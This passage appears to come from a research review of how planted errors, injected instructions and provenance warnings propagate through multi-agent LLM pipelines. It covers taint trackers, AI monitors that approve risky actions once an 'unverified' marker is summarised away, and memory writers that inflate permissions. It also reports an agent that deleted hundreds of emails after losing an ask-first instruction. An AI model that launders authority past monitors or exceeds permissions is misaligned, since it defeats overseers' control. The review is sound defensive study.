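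The false alarms were even more concentrated. TaintBench contains 14 scenarios in which the sink is about the same topic as the source but doesn't derive from it, and NeuroTaint flagged all 14. It raised only two false alarms on the other 186 scenarios without a flow.

Topical overlap is normal in an agent's work. If the purchasing agent reads thirty pages about Northgate Pumps and only one changes the email, NeuroTaint may also flag many of the other 29 because they are about the same company. The overseer would then be no closer to knowing which page misled the agent.

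Flows are also probably much more common in TaintBench than in practice. If 1% of cases contained a flow, the same recall and overall false alarm rate of 8% would give a precision of about 11%. With no topical overlap, precision would be about 47%.

Cai and colleagues may have raised precision further by setting the similarity threshold at 0.95 instead of 0.60 for what they call safe-control policies. If those policies apply to scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the settings gave the tracker part of the correct answer.

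The baseline in these tests was FIDES, an earlier information-flow system, which had a recall of 0.540 and a precision of 0.505. Because it relies on paths from source to sink, it flagged 94 of 140 ordinary controls in which a source and a sink were present but unconnected. Its low recall is harder to interpret because it flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. It may not have worked properly with those frameworks. On the other 16, its recall was 108 out of 160, or 68%.

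NeuroTaint's advantage also disappears on benchmarks that other researchers wrote. Both systems had a recall above 0.98 on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injection tests, and scored identically on selected cases from ToolEmu, which tests agents for unsafe behaviour. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions, so they don't test whether a tracker can distinguish cases where information flows from a source to a sink from cases where the two merely appear together.

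### Adding a reviewer

Cai and colleagues then added a second stage, in which a language model reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged and decided which actions to block as unsafe. A flow now counted as found only if both stages caught it.

| Reviewer | Real flows kept (of 187) | Recall after both stages | False alarms left (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 126 | 0.630 | 0 |
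| GPT-4.1 | 169 | 0.845 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 172 | 0.860 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 179 | 0.895 | 0 |

NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows and Opus 4.6 kept 95.7% of those, so by the product rule their combined recall was 89.5%. Opus 4.6 reviewed only the scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, so even a perfect reviewer in its place could not have recovered the 13 flows that NeuroTaint missed or raised recall above 93.5%.

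In exchange, the reviewers removed nearly all the false alarms. This result may not carry over, because their instructions listed topical overlap as a reason to call a flow safe, and topical overlap caused 14 of the 16 false alarms. An overseer who didn't know the tracker's weakness in advance couldn't write such specific instructions.

The reviewers also had a different task from NeuroTaint. Cai and colleagues told them to assume that the flow was real and to judge only whether the action was unsafe. GPT-4.1 mini rejected 61 real flows, but it may have done so in some cases because it classified the action as harmless. The drop to 0.630 therefore doesn't measure how well it would trace influence.

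### PRISM and single model calls

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary programs that call a language model and use its answer. Such a program fills in a prompt template with data, such as a customer's message, and passes the model's output to other code. An attacker's text could therefore pass through the model into a database query or a shell command.

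The PRISM system works in two steps. It first compares each value in the prompt with the model's output and chooses from 25 labels, such as "Translation", "Binary Decision" and "Ignored". GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 each propose labels, and PRISM keeps those that at least two of them support. If every remaining label means the value had no visible effect, PRISM reports no flow. Otherwise, another model reads the program to decide whether the output reaches the dangerous operation.

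Xu and colleagues tested this on 353 pairs, each made up of an input value and a dangerous operation, from 62 Python files. Three human reviewers judged 110 of the pairs to be real flows.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every pair | 31.2% | 100% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 directly | 69.4% | 39.1% |
| PRISM with GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 93.6% |

The first row is conservative propagation, which misses nothing but is wrong more than two-thirds of the time. PRISM's labels can only rule flows out, so its high recall must come from giving GPT-5.5 an easier question. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 had to work out both what the language model did with the value and where the output went. In PRISM, it only has to follow the output through the code.

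The labels sometimes rule out real flows. Of 30 pairs that included the label "Ignored", four were real. Xu and colleagues mention a system prompt that the labellers marked as ignored even though it shaped the style of the output. The total number of errors is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. Its error analysis lists 17 missed flows and 17 false alarms, but the rates for GPT-5.5 imply 7 and 39, and the rates for the other three models don't match either.

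The human reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the value could affect the dangerous operation. This is a weaker condition than influence in an actual run, which requires that the value changed what happened. PRISM's recall therefore measures how well it finds possible attack routes.

The 93.6% recall figure covers only one model call. Xu and colleagues suggest handling a chain by labelling each call in turn, but they haven't tested this. If recall stayed at 93.6% for every call and misses were independent, recall over four calls would be 77%.

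NeuroTaint's recall is almost the same, at 93.5%, but it already includes any losses at the hops between source and sink, because NeuroTaint compares the two directly. Raising 0.935 to the fourth power would count those losses twice.

### RTBAS and exact labels

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested RTBAS, a tracker that works while the agent is running. Before each action, a screener picks out the parts of the agent's history that the action depends on, and the action inherits their labels. RTBAS hides any restricted parts the screener did not pick out, so if the screener misses a dependency, the agent is more likely to fail the task than to leak data.

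Zhong and colleagues tested two screeners on 37 hand-written tasks involving shopping, payments and flight bookings. One is a language model that reads the history and names the relevant parts. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For each tool call, the researchers checked whether the screener had identified exactly the right categories of private data, such as a credit card number or a home address.

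The language model got the label exactly right 70% of the time, and the attention method did so 57% of the time. By this measure, the attention method was hardly any better than labelling every call with all the private data in the context, which was right 56.7% of the time.

A label can be wrong because it includes too many categories or because it omits some. Only omissions lose track of data, so exact-label accuracy doesn't measure recall and shouldn't be used in the product rule. A related test of when RTBAS prompted the user for confirmation gives a better estimate. A system that never prompted the user was wrong in 19 of the 37 tasks, which implies that those 19 needed confirmation. Each screener missed four of them, so its recall was about 15 out of 19, or 79%. The language-model screener prompted the user unnecessarily in three tasks and the attention-based screener in six.

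### Misses and flows that never happened

When Cai and colleagues ran TaintBench with stronger models as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall appeared to drop sharply, from 0.905 with GPT-4.1 to 0.521 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6.

They suggest that the stronger models often stopped the attack before it reached the sink. TaintBench's labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, not what happened in a particular run. If Opus 4.6 ignores a planted instruction, TaintBench still labels the scenario a flow and counts NeuroTaint's correct report of no flow as a miss.

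Let h be the share of intended flows that happen, and r the tracker's recall on those flows. If the tracker flags only flows that happen, the measured recall is h × r. A result of 0.547 could mean that 59% of the intended flows happened and NeuroTaint still found 93.5% of them, or that all of them happened and it found 54.7%. The published figures are consistent with both cases and with anything in between.

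Other evidence suggests that h varies a lot between models. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce every closed prompt injection vulnerability in OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked, and the researchers attribute the failure of the rest to the models' safety training. In the experiment on social media comments, Hsu and colleagues found that the strength of the comments' effect on the first agent varied fourfold depending on which model it used.

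But r may also have changed. If stronger models resist obvious attacks and fail only on subtle ones, the remaining flows will be harder to trace than those in the average TaintBench scenario. Evaluators could check this by scoring the tracker only on runs where swapping in neutral content would have changed the action.

### Does recall fall with depth?

The evaluations of NeuroTaint, PRISM and RTBAS don't report recall separately for chains of two, four or eight hops. TaintBench comes closest, with a group of 42 flows that pass through several rewrites. NeuroTaint found 35 of these (83%) and 40 of the other 43 flows that depend on similar meaning (93%). We would expect lower recall after several rewrites, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the 42 flows were independent, the 95% confidence interval for their recall would run from 69% to 92%. They aren't fully independent,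 because many are versions of the same template.

Some researchers report results by session length instead. Hou and colleagues tested LMLineage on sessions of 3, 10 and 40 turns and found accuracies of 56%, 55% and 63%. But a long session doesn't necessarily contain a long chain, because the answer in turn 40 may come straight from a page the agent fetched in that turn.

The same study shows how tracing errors limit the tools that rely on tracing. Hou and colleagues used LMLineage to detect when an agent had stopped using a document, so that a short digest could replace it. The detector never picked the wrong document, but its recall was only 0.30. In seven of ten test sessions, LMLineage attributed the document's content to the user's question from the start. It therefore never recorded the document as in use and couldn't detect when the agent stopped using it.

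*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that blocked 94.3% of successful injections on two public benchmarks, a figure that combines attacks of every depth. The defence records where each piece of data came from using the agent's own reports, which its designers don't fully trust. *AgentLoupe* (2026) tracks labels through an operating system's processes, files and network connections. Its developers say they haven't measured how often it loses labels or adds false ones, and they call for tests on chains with known answers.

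Researchers who try to identify the agent and step that caused a multi-agent system to fail have studied length more closely. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that accuracy tends to fall as the log gets longer, and suggests that irrelevant material hides the original error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divided logs into six groups by length and found that two methods designed to follow the structure of a run were worse at identifying the responsible agent on some of the longer logs. Neither paper separates the effect of the number of hops from the effect of the amount of text.

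*The Hallucination Snowball* has a more suitable design. It follows the same 346 planted errors through four stages and tests the detectors separately at each one. Those detectors look for false statements rather than trace influence, but evaluators could test a taint tracker the same way by planting a source, confirming at each hop that it still had an influence, and running the tracker there. Measuring a recall of about 0.9 to within three percentage points would take nearly 400 confirmed flows at each depth.

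## Does evidence of an error fade as text is rewritten, and do earlier checks help?

A false number is easiest to catch while it appears next to the name of what it measures. Later agents may turn it into a percentage and then into a sentence about business conditions, leaving a checker with less to compare with the source. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Prabhjot Singh and Bhushan Pawar measured this effect by inserting 346 errors into a chain of four agents and looking for them after each step.

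### One altered figure, four agents

The agents write financial analysis. A Researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer turns the results into a short narrative, and a Reviewer checks that the narrative is internally consistent. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text. The tasks came from 140 questions in FinanceBench, a public set of company-filing questions with known answers. After the Researcher finished, a program changed two or three numbers in its text, shifting dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

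Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold:

| Agent | What happens to the figure |
|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs were $71.2 billion (the true figure is $63.1 billion). |
| Analyst | Costs rose 8.3% in a year. |
| Writer | Supply chain problems pushed costs up 8.3% to $71.2 billion. |
| Reviewer | Approves the analysis as well structured and soundly reasoned. |

A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, costs actually fell by about 4%, and the Writer has explained a rise that never happened. The Reviewer can't detect this because the narrative is consistent and the Reviewer has no filings to compare it with.

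### Detection after each step

The pipeline ran on GPT-4o mini, and two detectors checked the text after every step. The first, a GPT-4o judge, flagged figures that looked suspicious but had no access to the filings. The second, a matching program, compared the numbers with the known answers, the supporting passages and the Researcher's original text.

| Text by | GPT-4o judge | Matching program | At least one |
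|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors lost more than 20 percentage points. More than half of each drop happened at the first handoff, when the Analyst turned raw figures into changes and ratios. The Reviewer's edits made little difference.

Without the filings, a judge can only assess whether a number is plausible. Singh and Pawar also gave the Researcher's altered text to four other models, whose detection rates ranged from 51% for Llama 3 70B to 87% for Qwen3.5-397B. The models caught 71–98% of altered percentages but only 49–86% of altered dollar amounts, probably because a large company's costs would still look plausible if they were 15% higher. Singh and Pawar project that Qwen would catch 60–65% of errors in the final report, assuming that its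 detection rate would fall as GPT-4o's did. They didn't test this assumption.

They also don't report how often the judges flagged correct figures. A judge that flags many numbers will catch many errors by luck. This might explain some of the eight cases in which both detectors missed an error in the Researcher's text but at least one caught it in a later text.

### Disguised figures and missing figures

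A detector may miss an error because rewriting has disguised it, or because the altered figure is no longer in the text. In a separate experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline without any checks and counted the altered figures that remained. The Researcher's text contained 96.8% of them, the Analyst's 92.2%, the Writer's 65.9% and the Reviewer's 60.7%. More than a third had therefore disappeared without any check to remove them.

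This could explain much of the fall in detection. If the judge flagged only figures that were still in the text, it caught 74% of those in the Researcher's text, 66% in the Analyst's, 81% in the Writer's and 84% in the final report. In that case, errors became harder to spot at the first handoff, but the later falls in detection came entirely from lost content.

However, this calculation combines Singh and Pawar's detection results from GPT-4o mini agents with their survival results from Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, and the two models may drop different figures. The same calculation for the matching program gives an impossible 111% in the final report. Either the GPT-4o mini agents kept more of the altered figures, or the program also flagged other numbers, such as percentages calculated from them. Measuring detection and survival on the same texts would show how much of the fall comes from each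 cause.

The errors that both detectors missed provide some evidence from a single pipeline. In the Researcher's text, both missed 2.3% of errors, as expected if their misses were independent. By the final report, their misses overlapped more than independence would predict. Missing figures would produce this pattern, since neither detector can find a number that isn't in the text. Errors disguised well enough to get past both detectors would also produce it.

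An altered figure can also affect a report that no longer states it. For example, a report might say that costs rose 8.3% without mentioning the altered figure, $71.2 billion. The survival count appears to include only errors where the altered number itself is still in the text, so it would omit this one even though the false percentage still affects the report's conclusion.

### Comparing early and late checks

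The experiment on where to place checks compared three versions of the Gemini 2.5 Flash pipeline. One had no checks, one had a check after the final agent, and one had checks at all three handoffs. Each check used a matching program that allowed a 2% difference from the reference values. When a check at a handoff found a wrong figure, it added a note giving the next agent the correct value.

| Result | No check | End check | Checks at every handoff |
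|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors counted as corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one at all. But the end check ran after the last agent had finished, and no one acted on what it found, so its survival rate could hardly improve. The 58.4% is in effect a second measurement of the pipeline without corrections, and its difference from 60.7% is probably due to chance.

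The experiment therefore shows that correcting errors removes many of them, but not how many an end check would remove if it could send the report back for revision. To find out, researchers could place a single check at each position in turn, with the same power to correct errors each time.

There are still good reasons to expect early checks to do better. If a check corrects the $71.2 billion before the Analyst uses it, no one calculates the 8.3% or invents a supply chain explanation for it. A late check would have to find and repair the figure, the percentage and the explanation. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking handoffs against fixed rules, similarly argues that later agents may treat an earlier mistake as authoritative and build on it, as when an invented discount leads to an incorrect invoice. But such a system can reject only errors that break one of its rules.

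Errors don't always become permanent after the first handoff. *EAIR* (2026) tested teams of agents on simulated office work in which a manager's approval was missing. Signs that information had changed in transit appeared in 96 of 150 runs, but in 60 of those the error didn't reach the customer.

Singh and Pawar's checks also used a list of correct answers, which many overseers lack. An overseer without one could instead compare each text with its source. This would catch a number that a model changed while summarising, but not the false account number in the Northgate example, because that error is in the trade directory itself and the summary would match it.

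### The cost of correction

Singh and Pawar report that checks at every handoff lowered quality by 0.51 points compared with a check at the end, from 4.44 to 3.93. This estimate is very uncertain. The end check didn't change the reports, so only chance should separate its score from the 4.16 for no check. Those two scores differ by 0.28, more than the 0.23 between no check and checks at every handoff.

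The scores also measure only internal consistency, so a coherent report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate report with a number missing.

The checks caught 266 errors, but in 87 of these cases the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one, which left some reports with numbers missing. Singh and Pawar attribute most of the loss in quality to these gaps, and suggest putting the correct value directly into the agent's context instead of relying on the agent to follow a note.

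In a review of the 266 interventions, only one had rejected a correct value. However, 266 is also the number of planted errors the checks caught, so the review may not have covered false alarms about unaltered figures.

### Why the last check found so little

The three checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the 346 errors. Singh and Pawar interpret the last rate as evidence that 89.3% of errors had become almost impossible to recover by the time the Writer finished. But the earlier checks had already led agents to remove most of the altered figures, so few were left for the third check to flag.

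| Check on text by | Altered figures still in that text | Errors flagged | Flagged as a share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

If every flag refers to a figure still in the text, as the last column assumes, the second check did almost as well as the first. The third did worse, but it caught 43% of the figures that remained rather than 10.7%. Figures that survive two rounds of correction are also likely to be the hardest to match, so the Writer's rewriting may not have caused even this drop.

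The table also casts doubt on the claim that the first check is worth more than the other two combined. The first check flagged 75.4% of errors, but 70.2% of the altered figures still appeared in the Analyst's text, compared with 92.2% when there were no checks. Most of the removal happened at the next step, where the Writer dropped 65% of the altered figures it received when there were checks and 29% when there weren't. The first check's notes may have taken effect late, or the second check may have caused most of the removal. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because whenever it used checks, it used all three.

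### Checks that miss the same errors

If the three checks had missed errors independently, the formula for repeated checks says that together they would have caught

1 − 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 89.4%

of the errors, or 309 of the 346. They actually caught 76.9%, or 266.

The first check caught 261 errors and missed 85. The other two caught only five of those 85, but would have caught about 48 if misses were independent. The second check flagged at least 174 of the 261 errors that the first had caught, but at most five of the 85 that the first had missed.

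The likely reason is that all three checks ran the same program against the same reference values. For example, the program could fail to match "71200, in millions" with "$71.2 billion", and it would then fail again at every handoff where the figure took that form. Repeating this check gives the overseer a second chance to correct an error it has already found, but almost no chance to find a new one.

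Some of the 85 had also disappeared from the text. Of the 80 errors that no check caught, at least 24 were gone by the end, since only 56 altered figures remained in the final reports. Singh and Pawar multiply the three miss rates to predict that 10.6% of errors will survive, which is not far from the 16.2% they measured. They assume that misses are independent, which makes the prediction too low, but they also ignore figures that disappear on their own, which raises it, so the two mistakes partly cancel out.

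The model judges tended to miss the same errors as well. In the Researcher's text, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 errors and Qwen3.5-397B missed 45. They had 30 misses in common, compared with about 12 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was 0.34. Across all six pairs of judges, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, close to the correlations in larger panels of model judges.

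The difference between percentages and dollar amounts explains little of this overlap, since calculating the expected number separately for each type of figure raises it only from 12 to 14. The judges must have found many of the same individual figures plausible. Adding Gemini to Qwen still raised the share of errors that at least one of them caught from 87% to 91%.

Even a perfect check can't prevent errors that arise after it. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical study of how to allocate a limited budget for checks, distinguishes errors an agent inherits from errors it makes itself. Checking an agent's input removes only the inherited ones. The study's results assume that failures are independent, so they don't directly apply to checks that tend to miss the same errors.

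### Which details survive repeated rewriting

The financial pipeline has only three handoffs, but other researchers have studied much longer chains by having language models play the telephone game, in which each player passes on a message from the previous one. One early study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts. It found that small biases in each model's output could build up and move these properties towards certain stable values.

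Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through a chain of 100 steps. At each step, Gemini 3 Flash received the text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. They repeated the whole chain 100 times and tracked 26 details. On average, about nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. By the end, the article was about 50 words long.

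| Type of detail | Survival after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Place name | 100% |
| Organisation, sum of money, quantities | About half or more |
| Dates, vote count, people's names | 25–50% |
| Percentages, quotations, claims, hedges, durations | Under 25% |

Half of the hedges, words such as "likely" that show how sure a speaker is, disappeared after one step, while the statements they qualified often remained. A text can therefore keep a sum of money but lose the words that would help a reader judge whether to believe it. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, people found texts from the end of such chains more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

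Rewriting doesn't always make text sound more certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten had moved close to 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. The tentative versions had become more confident and the most confident ones more moderate.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found a clearer drift towards certainty when models paraphrased single sentences from radiology reports. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. With sentences from scientific papers, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

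Larger models had the same problem. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote scientific findings as news, it changed the level of certainty in 56% of them, compared with 75% for Haiku 4.5. Across five models, adding instructions to preserve meaning and certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but roughly 40% of the rewrites still changed it.

Settings that preserve facts when text is rewritten may not preserve expressions of uncertainty. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One article began with a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs destroyed a passing car worth £50,000. After 100 rounds through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. The number stayed the same, but the currency and the events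 changed.

Mohamed and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B preserved facts better at a low temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random. But Belem and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero made changes in certainty more common. The two groups used different models and tasks, so their findings don't directly contradict each other.

### When models copy faithfully

Much of this loss depends on what the models are asked to do. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, asked models to pass on a complete brief containing twelve facts, without shortening it. After six hops, DeepSeek V4 Flash had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five formats. It kept every fact when the brief was in ordinary prose and it was told to keep every name and number exact. The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 61% to 82%, depending on the format.

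Zeng suggests that information collapses only when the relaying model is weak or the steps transform the content. The Analyst and Writer in the financial pipeline both have to transform content, as does any agent that writes a summary.

Faithful copying also preserves errors. Zeng replaced a person's name with a false one after the third hop in chains that used the small Qwen model. Three hops later, the false name was still there in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, about the same as for true names. The other eleven facts showed no detectable damage, but none of them depended on the name. An altered cost figure, by contrast, would change every ratio that an analyst calculates from it.

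Even strong models make mistakes when they transform long documents. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to make pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first, such as splitting a ledger by category and then merging it again. After 20 edits, similarity to the original document averaged 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 72% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o, which is about 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored 15%, so models newer than these may well do better.

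Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the damage to a small number of edit pairs that each lowered the score by at least ten points. Most Gemini 3.1 Pro runs had no drop that large, which may be why the model's scores fell more slowly than the product rule predicts. Gemini scored 96.8% after the first pair. At that rate it would have scored 72% after ten pairs, but it scored 81%.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly corrupted it. The stronger models' mistakes are harder to notice in one respect, because a corrupted ledger can still have no entries missing.

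Agents also influence each other through written reasons, not only through numbers. In the experiment on social media comments, Hsu and colleagues varied what each agent passed to the next. The later agents' views shifted by 0.097 when they received the full message, 0.067 when they received only the written reasons, and 0.021 when they received only the numerical ratings. A program that checks numbers, like the one in the financial pipeline, would have nothing to compare in those reasons.

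## Do warnings and origin labels survive summaries and memory?

A warning such as "unverified" protects a later reader only if that reader sees it and takes it into account. Many agent systems store such warnings as ordinary words in a message, so any model that rewrites the message can drop them. The telephone-game experiments showed that hedges often disappear while the statements they qualify remain. Losing the hedge on a statement such as "this payment is authorised" can change what an agent does.

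### Removing the word "unverified"

Hu, in *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), measured this effect on monitors, which are models that read a proposed action and approve or refuse it. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard, and 16 routine safe ones. Each monitor saw every action with four different notes:

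| Condition | What the note says about authorisation |
|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing |
| Marker visible | (UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized |
| Marker lost | This action is authorized |
| Verified | VERIFIED: this action is authorized |

The table below gives seven of the 11 monitors' approval rates for the risky actions. For the open models, each rate is the average probability of answering "approve" rather than a count of decisions.

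| Monitor | No claim | Marker visible | Marker lost | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first five monitors responded clearly to the marker. Once it was gone, they approved a bare claim of authorisation almost as often as a verified one. The other six monitors approved most of the risky actions even with the marker. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of them when the note contained no claim and 99% when it contained a claim marked as unverified, so for this monitor the marker had failed before any model rewrote the note.

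The third note lacks both the marker and the words "Planner-Agent asserts that", so the comparison tests the loss of the claim's source as well as the marker. In a separate test of different wordings, the importance of the source depended on the monitor. With only the words "requester-reported", approval was 19% on Llama-3.1-8B but 87% on Qwen2.5-14B. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero on all three monitors in that test.

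Hu found a weaker version of the same effect on requests that other researchers had written. Across nine open models, adding a claim that a supervisor had authorised the request raised approval of harmful prompts from 16% to 30%, and of unsafe tool calls from 53% to 74%. When the claim was marked as unverified, approval still rose, but only to 23% and 63%.

### Which steps lose the label

Hu measured how often ordinary rewriting removes the label by having Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 check the outputs of five summarisers and five memory compressors, which shorten a message into a stored note. The summarisers lost the unverified status in 10–13% of 60 outputs, depending on the checker. Nearly all the losses came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

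The memory compressors did much worse, losing the status in 36% (Mistral-7B) to 90% (Llama-3.1-8B) of notes. Llama had kept it in all 12 of its sampled summaries, so the difference probably comes from the task, where a memory note leaves less room for caveats.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* reports even higher rates for small models. Six models with up to 14 billion parameters wrote memories without being told to track sources. In 96–100% of cases, they presented outside content as the user's own history or an established workflow. The cases came from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted instructions.

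Multiplying Hu's rates for separate steps would not predict the result for a whole chain. When Hu tested Qwen2.5-7B alone as a memory compressor, it lost the status in 60% of notes, but a chain that used the same compressor kept the warning's wording in 59% of outputs. The two tests used different items and scoring.

### When the words survive but the warning fails

In this chain, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised each marked message, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary into a memory note, and a separate monitor read the note.

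| Monitor | Risky actions approved: marker intact | After the chain | Safe actions refused: marker intact | After the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

The chain made the monitors approve far more risky actions, but it also stopped them refusing safe ones. With the marker intact, they approved an average of 3% of risky actions and 32% of safe ones. After the chain, they approved 68% and 100%. The gap between safe and risky actions was about the same, at 29 and 32 percentage points. The warning had made the monitors more cautious about everything without helping them tell safe actions from risky ones.

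Hu then replaced the summariser with Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the share of outputs that kept the warning's wording from 59% to 98%. Approval of risky actions fell by only about ten points, to 48% on Qwen2.5-7B and 43% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0% to 4% when the marker was intact. The summaries typically stated the authorisation as the main point and added at the end that verification was not available.

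Results from the first version of the chain suggest the same. It removed the warning's wording from the notes for 15 of the 40 risky actions, and the monitors approved 68–85% of those actions. The overall averages imply that the monitors also approved 50–79% of the 25 actions whose notes kept the wording. An overseer who searched the notes for the word "unverified" would therefore learn little about which ones would mislead a monitor.

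The memory step may have caused much of the damage. In a test without it, the same Llama summariser raised approval by only six points. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the 48% and 43% figures run from about 30% to 60%. The ten-point improvement could therefore be due to chance, but even the lower ends of those intervals are far above 4%.

When Hu added a warning tag to the end of the 15 notes that had lost their warning, approval fell by 15–27 points but was still between 41% and 69%. Eleven of those notes had also lost the claim of authorisation, so the warning had nothing to qualify. The other four could account for at most 27 points of the original 68–85% approval. Something else about the rewritten notes, perhaps their shorter or more assertive wording, must also have made the monitors more willing to approve.

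Instructing the monitors to accept only verified authorisation removed the effect of losing the marker for two Qwen models but increased it for a third. With the same instruction, Llama-3.1-8B approved only 2% of safe requests even when the note listed the authorisation as verified.

### Do newer models keep track of sources?

Most of Hu's monitors are small or old, but newer models have similar problems with memory. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. The user stated the claim in one history, while in the other it came from a source with no authority over the later action, such as a third-party report about where the user lives.

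Each model wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least some claims were stored with more authority than their source justified. The other combination avoided this only because it kept none of the claims.

Many of the failure rates look better than they are because the models left claims out. On average, the models omitted 74% of the claims that lacked authority, stored 18% with too much authority, and stored 8% correctly. About two-thirds of the claims that reached memory had therefore lost the limits their source placed on them. GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall failure rate, at 5%, but it kept only 11% of the claims and gave almost half of those too much authority.

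When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the claim, the failure rate rose from 22% to 56%. The rate fell to 10% when they told the models to preserve the speaker, the degree of uncertainty and any endorsement, and the models still kept about as many claims.

Another experiment tested how agents act on such memories. When the memory did not mention the source, agents took the action in 50% of cases where they shouldn't have and 49% of cases where they should have, so they could not tell these cases apart. Mentioning the source in the memory's text lowered the first rate only to 41%. Adding a correct label in a separate field lowered it to 6% when the text left out the source and 3% when the text included it. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception, with 33% and 13%, because it sometimes ignored the label.

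A separate field helps only if no model rewrites it. Hu put the unverified status either in a structured field inside the message or in ordinary prose, then passed the whole message through a summariser. No single format was reliable with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With Llama, the status survived 10% of the time in the structured field and always in prose. With Qwen, it survived at least 85% of the time in the field and at most 25% in prose.

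### Memory that changes many times

Some agents update the same memory after every session, and each update adds a hop. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied how permissions change in such memories when there is no attacker. They mention a February 2026 case in which an email agent's software condensed the conversation and dropped the owner's instruction to ask before acting. The agent then deleted over two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

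In one test case, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrows the permission to lunches. A later entry in the purchasing system lists the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The entry cannot change the permission, but the model that maintains the memory adds refreshments to the recorded permission. A second model, the executor, sees only the memory and places an order for refreshments.

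Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models, including Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.3, as memory writers on histories of 5 to 18 blocks. When the writers produced structured memory records from the full history at once, executors carried out 0.8% of the requests they should have refused. The rate was 27.7% when the writers saw only the previous memory and the newest block at each update. For free-text memories, the rates were 1.3% and 14.9%.

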